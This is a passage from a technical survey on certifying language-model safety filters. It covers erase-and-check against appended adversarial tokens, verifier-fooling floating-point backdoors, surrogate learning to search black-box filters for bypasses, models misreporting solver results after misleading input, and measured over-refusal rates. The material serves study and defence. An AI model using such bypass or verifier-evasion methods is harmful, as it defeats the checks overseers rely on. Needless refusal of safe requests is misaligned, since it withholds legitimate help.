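Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings. A verifier can define a box around each embedding, but most points in the box don't correspond to any word. Some earlier methods instead prove that a classifier's decision stays the same when someone replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. This makes it clear which inputs the proof covers, but an attacker doesn't have to use the list. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that attackers also don't need to keep their changes small or inconspicuous. They can add a long string of nonsense to a request if that gets it past the filter.

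### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues chose a domain that doesn't depend on meaning at all: a harmful prompt plus a limited number of extra tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, wraps around an existing filter. If the extra tokens can only come at the end, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
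3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the homework filter recognises "Solve 3x = 12", but fails when someone adds four irrelevant words. If these words make up at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The filter flags it, so erase-and-check blocks the longer prompt too. In symbols, for every added text α of at most d tokens,

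Filter flags P → erase-and-check flags P + α

The proof requires no knowledge of how the filter works. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ endings of 20 tokens, and running the filter 21 times protects against all of them.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, because the method then has to try more deletions. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 30-token prompt that may contain up to six added tokens.

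| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters, one based on Llama 2 and one on DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. The DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt when checking deletions of up to two scattered tokens, and 28 seconds when checking up to six. It took only 0.3 seconds when the deleted tokens formed a single block of up to 30.

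The guarantee depends on the filter detecting the harmful prompt without the added tokens. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT detected all 120 in its test set. These are also the "certified" detection rates, because the theorem guarantees that added tokens can't reduce them. But the rates are estimated from samples, and even for new prompts from the same source, 120 detections out of 120 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5%, by the 3/n rule. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because deleting tokens can't restore the original wording.

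Each additional check also increases the chance that the filter blocks a harmless prompt by mistake. When the method deleted text only from the end of the prompt, the two versions still accepted at least 97% and 98% of harmless prompts. Llama 2 did worse when the method had to try deleting blocks anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

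Kumar and colleagues also tried a version that checks only a random sample of the deletions. They used an automated search to find endings that would get harmful prompts past a DistilBERT filter. When the filter checked no deletions, 20-token endings got every harmful prompt through. Checking a random 30% of the deletions caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts. This takes much less computation than checking every deletion, but it loses the guarantee.

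### Boxes around internal representations

Kezins and colleagues avoid distances between texts because their boxes lie inside the classifier. They trained three filters themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and their 10,000 harmful examples are toxic texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset. Each filter turns a text into a long list of numbers x, and its last layer turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

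z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The proof covers only this last layer. Suppose the box limits each number xᵢ to the range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The lowest possible value of z is then

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

As with the linear homework filter, each term can take its worst value independently. The score rises with z, so if the score at z_min is above the threshold, the filter flags every input in the box and the result is UNSAT. Otherwise the result is SAT. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights.

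In an example with two inputs, the weights are 1 and −2, b = 0.5, and the box allows x₁ from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The first term is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals 1, and the second is lowest at x₂ = 1, where it equals −2. The minimum is therefore z_min = 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the result is SAT.

But this result may not apply to real texts. Suppose the box comes from just two toxic texts, at (1, 0) and (2, 1), which score 0.82 and 0.62, so the filter catches both. The low score occurs at (1, 1), an empty corner of the box. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to fit the data. Here, a rotated box would shrink to the line between the two points, where the lowest score is 0.62, and the result would change to UNSAT. However, rotation can't remove all the empty space in boxes built from real data.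 A box in 768 dimensions, a common size for small language models, has about 10²³¹ corners, and 10,000 texts can't come close to filling it.

The result was SAT for all three filters, both with one large box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. The study also replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions, bell-shaped clouds fitted to the data. Since the last layer is linear, the z values for each cloud follow an ordinary bell curve. If their mean and standard deviation were both 1, for example, 84% would lie above z = 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. The bottom row of the table gives the percentage above each filter's "optimal" threshold, which balances missed toxic texts against false alarms.

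| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Toxic texts caught in a test of 100 | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Share of the fitted distribution above the threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |

The last row, which Kezins and colleagues describe as certified coverage, is exact for the fitted distribution. That distribution may not match the real one, so the figures aren't lower bounds on how well the filters perform. For GPT-2, the figure is higher than the share of real toxic texts that the filter caught, and for BERT it is far lower.

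A lower, more cautious threshold raised coverage to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2, but it also made the filters nearly unusable. Based on the reported accuracy, BERT would have blocked 59 of the 100 harmless test texts and GPT-2 83. Llama's two thresholds were the same, so its coverage stayed at 80%.

The table also shows why the single boxes returned SAT. Each box contains all 10,000 toxic texts, and at least one of them scored far below the threshold, so the answer had to be SAT whatever the empty corners contained. Running the filter on the 10,000 texts would have shown the same thing and provided real witnesses, assuming the toxicity labels are right. The SAT results for the smaller boxes could come from real misses or from empty space, because the clustering method can leave unusual texts outside every box.

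### What SAT and UNSAT mean for real prompts

None of the boxes returned UNSAT, but such a result would have a clear meaning. Let R(p) be the internal representation of a prompt p. An UNSAT result proves that

for all prompts p, R(p) in the box → the filter flags p

The proof covers every prompt in the box, including prompts that nobody has tried. But a tester can't tell from a prompt's wording whether it falls inside the box without running the classifier, which produces the score anyway. The proof's practical value therefore depends on how many future harmful prompts will fall in the box.

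Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of 100 others fell inside. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the new texts. Even a proof that the filter flags everything in that box would not have covered about three-quarters of new toxic texts from the same dataset. Using several smaller boxes raised the share of new texts covered to at most 28%.

The paper attributes Llama's low figure to the way the larger model spreads out its representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one dimension, a new text has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and if they were independent, a new text would fall within all the ranges, and so inside the box, about 44% of the time. For 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation predicts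 86%, and the measured figure for GPT-2 was 83%.

A SAT result is harder to interpret, because the low-scoring point could be any of the following:

- The representation of a harmful prompt. The filter then has a real bypass.
- The representation of a harmless prompt that happens to lie inside the box. The low score is then correct.
- A point that no prompt produces. The result then has no consequence for users.

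GPT-2's single box also contained many of the harmless test texts. This is a concern because even a perfect classifier would give those texts low scores, so the solver would return SAT for it too.

Since nobody can turn the point back into a prompt, a tester can only look for known prompts with similar representations. If none of them bypasses the filter, the tester still does not know whether some other prompt would.

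Classifiers that use simple features of a text have a milder version of this problem. A solver might propose an impossible combination of features, such as a two-word message that contains "refund", "order" and "invoice". Kantchelian and colleagues note that their method can accept extra constraints to rule out such combinations. For a message, these would include a minimum length for each set of words. No comparable list of constraints is available for the internal representations of a language model.

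### Floating-point errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, because the exact result doesn't fit. The order of operations therefore matters:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Rounding can cause errors in the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and therefore couldn't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later presented methods for finding cases where two verifiers gave false guarantees. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network with hidden behaviour that triggers numerical errors in certain verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) repeated that attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* and got results for seven verifiers, three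 of which missed the hidden behaviour.

Szász and colleagues also identified a problem that more careful arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve. A proof can be correct for the ideal network but not hold for the one that is running, because the running network rounds. To show this, they took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a small component that calculates a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the computer's precision or the order in which it adds numbers. If the component detects a particular environment, it makes the network give wrong answers.

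One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time. Feng and Stiller's language models also gave different answers when their inputs were batched, although that difference was unintended.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all eight found the easiest and missed the best hidden. The precision backdoor worked as designed, but the best-hidden order-of-addition backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it is more theoretical than the others.

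These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results don't show how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary ones. A company that trains its own filter could guard against ordinary rounding errors by requiring a safety margin around the threshold. A margin offers little protection for a filter downloaded from an untrusted source, because a backdoor can change the score by any amount.

False guarantees are also hard to notice. In the 2025 competition, when two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply an input, and the organisers ran the network on it. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, there is no input to check. A checkable proof, like those in LRAT format, would help catch this kind of error, but not errors caused by rounding in the deployed network.

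Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves this problem, but they prove that simple bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network. The network must then always perform its calculations in the same order, so the operator can't let the software rearrange sums for speed. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors within known limits.

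## Rules learned from data or extracted from a black box

Besides analysing a classifier's weights, a solver can search readable rules that a program has derived from labelled examples. This search can be as complete as a search of hand-written rules. In other systems, people write the rules but a language model evaluates whether each condition holds. A proof then covers the rules but not the model's evaluations. A tester who can only send requests to a filter may analyse a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the filter's observed decisions. A proof about the surrogate applies to the real filter only where the two agree.

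### Rules learned from examples and then frozen

Suppose the online shop has records of 5,000 past refunds, each marked as paid or refused, and a program looks for the shortest rule that reproduces those decisions. Managers approved every large refund to an established customer and none to a new account, and staff refused every large refund that lacked approval. Two rules therefore fit the records perfectly: "block large refunds without approval" (L ∧ ¬M) and "block large refunds to new accounts" (L ∧ N). The records give no reason to prefer either, and the program happens to pick L ∧ N.

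Further records from the same period would not reveal the mistake, but a solver finds it immediately. The shop's written policy forbids L ∧ ¬M, so the bypass formula is

L ∧ ¬M ∧ (¬L ∨ ¬N)

The answer is SAT with N false, which describes a large, unapproved refund to an established customer. Once the rule is fixed, the solver handles it the same way whether or not a program learned it.

The solver finds the mistake only because the written policy is independent of the records. If the shop had also learned its specification from the records, the specification could be L ∧ N too. The solver would then return UNSAT, and the filter would still allow large, unapproved refunds to established customers.

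### When a language model reads the conditions

Many policies contain conditions that a program can't check directly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and found that only seven had requirements precise enough to verify. It then examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly through simple checks on tool calls. The share was 94% for the in-car assistant but only 60% for the medical assistant, whose policy the researchers had generated with language models.

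The other 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline's agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A solver can analyse that rule, but it is a different policy, because a customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay" has asked for compensation and would not get it.

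Agents broke the enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks without the code and in none with it. As in LEANGUARD's tests, the design guarantees the absence of violations. The more informative result is that, in every comparison, agents completed at least as many tasks with the code as without it.

If a language model reads the conditions instead, small errors add up. Suppose a policy has ten conditions and the model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all ten correctly is

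0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The effect of the remaining 18% depends on the rule. If the filter blocks a request only when all ten conditions hold, missing one condition lets a forbidden request through, so 18% of forbidden requests bypass the filter. If any one condition is enough to block, the filter wrongly blocks 18% of requests that meet none of them, and a forbidden request that meets exactly one gets through about 1.7% of the time.

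An adversary can change these odds by rewording a request until the model misinterprets it, and the proof about the rules will still be correct.

### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built a filter that uses a language model to read the text and a separate logic program to apply the rules. Phi-3, an older Microsoft model, drafts an answer to a user's request. The system then asks the same model 16 narrow questions, such as whether the request is educational or whether the draft refuses to help. For each question, it takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to one. ProbLog, a logic language for uncertain facts, combines the results according to written rules. If the probability of any safety violation exceeds 0.5, the system prompts the model to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if the draft probably refused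 a harmless request, the system prompts the model to answer it.

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the model refused. The system assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the draft refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". ProbLog multiplied the two to get about 0.54, so the system recommended a helpful answer.

Multiplying the two scores treats them as independent. It also means that a rule with two conditions, each scored 0.7, reaches only 0.49 and doesn't trigger. A draft could therefore get through even if the model rates the request as probably harmful and the draft as probably helping with it. Chatterji and colleagues also note that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.7 need not mean that the model is right 70% of the time.

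They tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that can sound dangerous. Another language model judged the results.

| Method | Unsafe requests answered | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy included in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model judges the draft | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard's 0.5% failure rate is one failure in 200 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. PL-Guard also uses many narrow questions, whereas the judge gives one verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the logic. The number of questions made some difference. With four conditions, the system answered 2.0% of unsafe requests and refused 16.4% of safe ones, while 24 conditions worked no better than 16.

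Correct logic can still lead to a failure if the model's probability estimates are wrong. In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and the probability that the draft gave harmful instructions at 0.107. ProbLog correctly calculated a 0.006 probability of a violation, and the system kept the draft. Chatterji and colleagues consider the benchmark's label debatable because the answer only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

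PL-Guard evaluates one conversation at a time and doesn't search for bypasses. A solver could search its rules for combinations of conditions that the policy forbids but the rules allow. An UNSAT result would apply only to conversations in which the model identifies those conditions correctly.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that translates both the policy and the text into logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. Language models first turn a company's policy document into a set of logical rules, M. Experts can review these rules in structured English and try them on test cases, some of which a solver generates. When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P and a claim C. An SMT solver then checks the formula

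M ∧ P ∧ ¬C

If the premises are consistent with the policy and the formula is UNSAT, the claim must be true under the rules, and the service labels it valid.

In one of the paper's examples, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly tells her that she can't. Her ticket costs $35.75 after discounts and tax, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar, with limits on its use and a smaller senior discount for visitors who use it. Buying exactly 15 credits lowers her total to $35.34. The solver found this case and did not label the answer valid. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the answer correct.

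The solver can't correct errors the language model makes in translation. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, an employee with two years of service asks about parental leave, which requires more than 12 months. The language model may not convert two years into 24 months unless the rule's author has explained that the variable counts months. AWS states that the translation step "may contain errors" while the solver's step is mathematically sound.

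The translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may label this statement valid. The service does list any text it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat this as a warning.

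To catch translation errors, the service has several language models translate the same text, and the solver checks whether the results are logically equivalent. By default, all the models must agree.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses, without defining accuracy. An and colleagues report results in more detail. Their main measure, which they call soundness, is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Unlike a sound proof method, a checker with 99% soundness can make some wrong approvals, and a checker that rejected everything would score 100%.

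The table shows results on ConditionalQA-logic, a benchmark with 1,131 valid statements and 558 others.

| Method | "Soundness" | Valid statements approved | Other statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 99.4% | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 99.2% | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
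| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

In its strictest setting, Amazon's system scored 99.4% for soundness, although 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It approved only 15% of the valid statements, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. The three judges, who used no solver, approved three times as many invalid statements and more than twice as many valid ones. Their approvals were wrong 7.6% of the time, but the difference from Amazon's system is small enough to be chance.

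An and colleagues designed the system for regulated industries, where approving a wrong answer is much worse than failing to approve a correct one. A rejected answer comes with an explanation that the chatbot can use to rewrite it. AWS says the service returns its findings without ever blocking anything, and the customer's software determines how to act on them.

Requiring three translations to agree reduced the number of wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the translations had failed independently, the reduction should have been far greater. One translation led to a wrong approval for 4.8% of the invalid statements, so three independent translations would all fail on about one in 9,000. The remaining ten errors could come from mistakes the models share, errors in the policy rules that all three translations use, or wrong labels in the benchmark.

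*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to avoid shared mistakes by checking a model's translation of a sentence into a formula against a reference that no language model wrote. A deterministic program converts a linguistic analysis of the sentence into reference formulas, and z3 checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to them. If the sentence contains an unsupported construction or z3 can't decide, the system gives no verdict.

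*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with solvers, takes a more optimistic view of translation. It argues that results can still be certified as long as a sound program makes the final check. It cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of maths problems, with the proof checker Lean verifying every accepted step. But the problems in miniF2F are already stated in formal language, which specifies exactly what the model has to prove. A filter has to start from ordinary text, and no proof checker can confirm that a formula translated from that text has the same meaning. The paper accepts that soundness becomes probabilistic when a learned model makes the final check.

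### After the solver has answered

A language model can also introduce errors when it reports the solver's result. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) a verified result to pass on to a user and placed misleading text in their input. In 61% of 480 trials, the model's conclusion contradicted the verified result. A warning in the model's instructions reduced this to 14%.

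In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only checks whether the model quoted the result correctly would miss them. Huang and Deng recommend having an ordinary program state the conclusion instead of the model.

A filter that blocks or passes requests automatically can easily follow this advice. PL-Guard doesn't follow it, because it gives the rule probabilities to the language model and prompts for a new answer. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the model may ignore the recommendation or follow it only in part.

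### Learning a filter from its answers

Sometimes the tester can't see the filter's rules at all. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, can reconstruct certain filters from their answers. It assumes that the filter is a finite automaton, which reads text one character at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. L* relies on two types of question:

- A membership query asks whether the filter blocks a particular string.
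- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the filter on every string. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

Suppose a forum blocks user names that contain two digits in a row. Its filter needs three states: the last character was not a digit, the last character was a single digit, and two consecutive digits have appeared. Here x stands for any letter and 7 for any digit.

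1. L* asks about the empty name, x and 7. The filter passes all three.
2. The simplest hypothesis is an automaton with one state that blocks nothing.
3. An equivalence query returns the counterexample 77, which the real filter blocks.
4. L* adds 7 and 77 to its list of starting strings and tries each with one more character. The filter passes both the empty name and 7, but if a 7 follows, it passes the first and blocks the second. They must therefore lead to different states, so L* now records what happens when a 7 follows each string.

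| Name so far | Decision | Decision if a 7 follows | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Pass | Pass | A |
| x | Pass | Pass | A |
| 7 | Pass | Block | B |
| 7x | Pass | Pass | A |
| 77 | Block | Block | C |
| 77x | Block | Block | C |
| 777 | Block | Block | C |

5. Strings with the same two decisions belong to the same state, so the new hypothesis has three states. The table also shows how they connect. For example, 7 leads to state B and 7x leads back to A.
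6. A second equivalence query finds no difference, and L* stops.

This took 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a filter with n states needs at most n equivalence queries.

A complete search of the finished automaton is easy. If the forum's policy forbids names that contain a four-digit year, a program can check every path through the automaton and prove that no such name gets through, whatever its length. If the policy forbids names with any two digits, even non-adjacent ones, the search returns 7x7 as a witness, meaning a forbidden name that gets through.

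### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

In practice, a tester who can only run a filter on inputs can't answer an equivalence query about it. Angluin's substitute is to draw random strings and compare the filter with the hypothesis on each one. If they differ on a string, that string is the counterexample for L*. If they agree on all of them, the tester accepts the hypothesis as probably close to the filter.

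Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that the accepted surrogate disagrees with the filter on at most 1% of draws. The test of the i-th hypothesis then needs

(1/0.01) × (ln(1/0.05) + i × ln 2)

draws, rounded up. That is 369 for the first hypothesis and 439 for the second. A single test would need only about 300, by the 3/n rule, but L* may test many hypotheses, and each test could wrongly accept a bad one. The extra draws limit this risk to 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which adds up to at most 5%.

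A complete search of a learned surrogate can miss inputs that bypass the real filter. Suppose the forum's software checks only the first 12 characters of a name, and the random test names have at most 10. The three-state surrogate will pass every test, and the proof that the surrogate blocks every four-digit year will be correct, but the forum will still accept a name with 12 letters followed by 2026.

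Even for names like those in the sample, a 1% disagreement can matter a lot. If only one name in 100 contains a year, the real filter could let every such name through while the surrogate blocks them all.

The proof also gives no better statistical bound than direct testing. If the surrogate blocks everything forbidden, every real bypass is a disagreement, so bypasses make up at most 1% of draws. The tester could have reached the same conclusion by drawing about 300 names and finding no bypass. The surrogate is more useful when the tester wants to check several policies, because the same 1% limit applies to all of them.

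Testing can prove that a surrogate matches the filter if the tester knows a limit on the filter's number of states. If the filter has at most ten states, for example, any difference from a three-state surrogate must show up in some string of at most 11 characters. A program can test all 4,095 such strings over a two-symbol alphabet, but the 95 printable ASCII characters give more than 10²¹. Nobody could justify assuming so few states for a filter based on a large language model.

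Exhaustive testing can also produce exact rules for a language model if the domain is small enough. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. With three documents, there are eight possible selections to give the model. A rule such as "whenever the selection includes document 2, the model recommends an ineffective treatment" is valid only if it holds for all four selections that include document 2. A single exception can rule out several candidate rules at once, which saves many tests.

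Earlier methods accepted rules that held with high probability. These rules have no exceptions in their domain, but that domain is one question with one set of documents, and 20 documents would allow more than a million selections. If a language model labels each treatment as ineffective or not, the rules also depend on those labels.

### Trying witnesses on the real filter

A witness from a surrogate is useful even if the surrogate is unreliable, because the tester can try it on the real filter. The procedure works as follows:

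1. Learn a surrogate from the filter's answers.
2. Search for a forbidden input that the surrogate passes.
3. Try this input on the real filter.
4. If the filter passes it, report a bypass. If the filter blocks it, use it as a counterexample to correct the surrogate, and return to step 2.

In the forum example, the first surrogate blocks nothing, so the search might propose 7777 as a name with a four-digit year, which the real filter blocks. L* can use this counterexample just as it used 77, and it arrives at the same three states without random draws.

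Program verifiers use a similar procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their simplified model includes everything the real program can do, so if the model contains no error, neither does the program. But a surrogate learned from a filter's answers may block inputs that the real filter passes, so even when the search finds no more bypassing inputs, the tester hasn't proved that the real filter has none.

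In 2016, Argyros and colleagues applied this approach to filters from the web firewalls ModSecurity and PHPIDS. Their version of L* handles groups of characters together and needed about one-fifteenth as many queries as standard methods. They replaced the equivalence query with a search for strings that belonged to a grammar of known attacks and got past the surrogate. When the real filter had no such bypass, the surrogate had learned about 90% of the filter's states on average. The missing states could make the surrogate wrong about inputs outside the grammar, and it could also be wrong about untested strings within the grammar.

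The team also learned models of web sanitizers, including ones whose code was not public, and translated them into the sanitizer language BEK. This let the team compare sanitizers from different companies, though any proof again applied only to the learned models.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L* to recurrent neural networks in 2018. These networks read text one symbol at a time, like an automaton, but their internal states are lists of numbers. The method divides these states into a limited number of regions to build a second automaton, which it compares with the one from L*. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's own classification shows which one needs correcting.

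The comparison revealed mistakes in networks that had correctly classified every string in their test sets, so it can reveal errors that ordinary sampling misses. But both automata are approximations, so they can agree with each other and still differ from the network. The method also requires access to the network's internal states, which testers of commercial filters rarely have.

### Retraining

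A certificate applies only to the version of the filter that the solver analysed. Amazon's service lets customers save a policy as a numbered version that can't change, so they can tell which rules a result refers to. If the shop learns new refund rules from newer records, it needs to run the solver again, which takes little time for a short set of rules. A policy comparison like Zelkova's would also show whether the new rules allow any refund that the old ones blocked.

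If the language model that reads the conditions is replaced, the proof about the rules remains valid because the rules haven't changed, but the measured error rates no longer apply. If accuracy on each of the ten conditions dropped from 98% to 95%, the chance of reading them all correctly would fall from 82% to 60%.

The tester of a black-box filter may not know that the provider has retrained it. Repeating the old membership queries can reveal a change, and repeating the old witnesses shows whether the provider has fixed the known bypasses. Even if all the answers stay the same, the tester needs new random draws, because the old ones were used to build the surrogate and can't independently test it against the new version. Some retraining is meant to make a filter block less, as when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to reduce false alarms. A surrogate of the old classifier would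 block many requests that the new one passes, and a proof based on that surrogate could miss any bypasses among them.

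## Theorems on the difficulty of certifying a filter

A shop that retrains its refund filter every month needs a new certificate each time, so the work required to produce one matters. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives part of the answer. For filters in general, finding a bypass and proving that none exists are both hard, and for some policies no filter can be perfect. These theorems don't contradict the solver proofs about small rule sets, because each theorem depends on assumptions that such rules don't meet.

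### Witnesses, certificates and NP

Complexity theorists consider a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time. The question "Does this filter have a bypass?" is in NP as long as the filter and the specification are themselves fast programs, because the bypass serves as the witness.

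A question belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has a short witness that can be checked quickly. "Is this filter free of bypasses?" belongs to co-NP because a single bypass proves the answer is "no". No known type of certificate for a "yes" answer is always short.

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three items. Likewise, the hardest problems in co-NP are called co-NP-complete. If even one of them always had short certificates that a program could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ.

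A formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one per hole, is obviously unsatisfiable. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution, a common type of proof that uses the same kind of clause-by-clause reasoning as CDCL solvers, needs exponentially many steps to show this.

### Leaks in a bounded domain

In September 2026, Feng and Stiller classified the difficulty of finding and ruling out leaks. Their setting has a model, a fast judge that recognises leaks, and limits on the lengths of prompts and answers. They prove that finding a leak is NP-complete. Certifying that there is none is co-NP-complete if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The same reasoning works for a filter if "leak" means "forbidden input that the filter passes".

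The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a model that leaks exactly when the formula has a solution. Take this formula:

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

The model reads a prompt of three digits as the values of a, b and c. If they satisfy the formula, it outputs the secret. Otherwise, it outputs a harmless string. The prompt 110 makes the second clause false, so the model outputs the harmless string. The prompt 101 satisfies both clauses, so the model outputs the secret.

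The same construction works for any 3-SAT formula, and the model is not much larger than the formula. A fast method for finding leaks in every such model would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. Proving that the model never leaks is the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

Very simple models are enough for this proof. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c holds exactly when

c − a − b ≥ −1

so a single unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can evaluate it. The model needs one such unit per clause, another to check that every clause holds, and a little circuitry to read the prompt and write the answer.

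Certifying a filter is even harder for an auditor who can't see inside the model. Any unchecked prompt could be the only one that leaks, so certifying a domain of 4,096 prompts takes 4,096 checks. An auditor who knows the model's structure may be able to rule out many prompts at once.

Feng and Stiller also ask whether some small change to a model would stop every leak while preserving a list of required harmless answers. This question is harder still, because even checking one proposed change means solving a co-NP-complete problem.

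Designers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by using an output filter that runs the judge on every answer and replaces each leak with a fixed safe message. The resulting system never leaks, whatever the model does, and the proof takes one line. This works because the judge is fast and defines exactly what counts as a leak, so it doesn't help when nobody can write such a judge.

### Limits on probability

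Many models generate text partly at random, so a prompt may produce a bad answer only some of the time. Suppose a shop will accept a homework assistant that breaks its rule in at most 10% of its answers to any prompt. One bad answer proves that the risk is above zero, but not that it is above 10%. To determine exactly whether it is, a checker has to compute the share of all possible random choices that leads to a bad answer.

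Feng and Stiller prove that comparing this share with a fixed limit is PP-complete, even for one known prompt. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of a program's possible random choices lead to "yes". Certifying the limit for every prompt is co-NP^PP-complete. co-NP^PP contains the problems that would be in co-NP if a checker could get instant answers to PP questions.

The proof uses a formula whose variables are split into two groups. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half the settings of the second. The first group becomes the prompt, and the second becomes the model's random choices.

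A limit of zero is easier to certify than a limit of 10%, because a single bad answer proves a violation. Certification is then only co-NP-complete.

Checking a known prompt against an exact 10% limit is so hard because its true risk might exceed the limit by an unimaginably small amount. Suppose instead that the shop knows that either every prompt has a risk of at most 9% or some prompt has a risk above 11%. Then 10,000 random answers to a suspicious prompt are enough to tell which case applies, with at most a 14% chance of error, and more answers reduce that chance. But the tester still has to find the suspicious prompt.

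The difficulty also depends on where the randomness enters. If a model's only random step is drawing its final answer from a table of probabilities it has computed, a checker can add up the probabilities of the forbidden answers, so certification is again in co-NP.

### A model that is easy to certify

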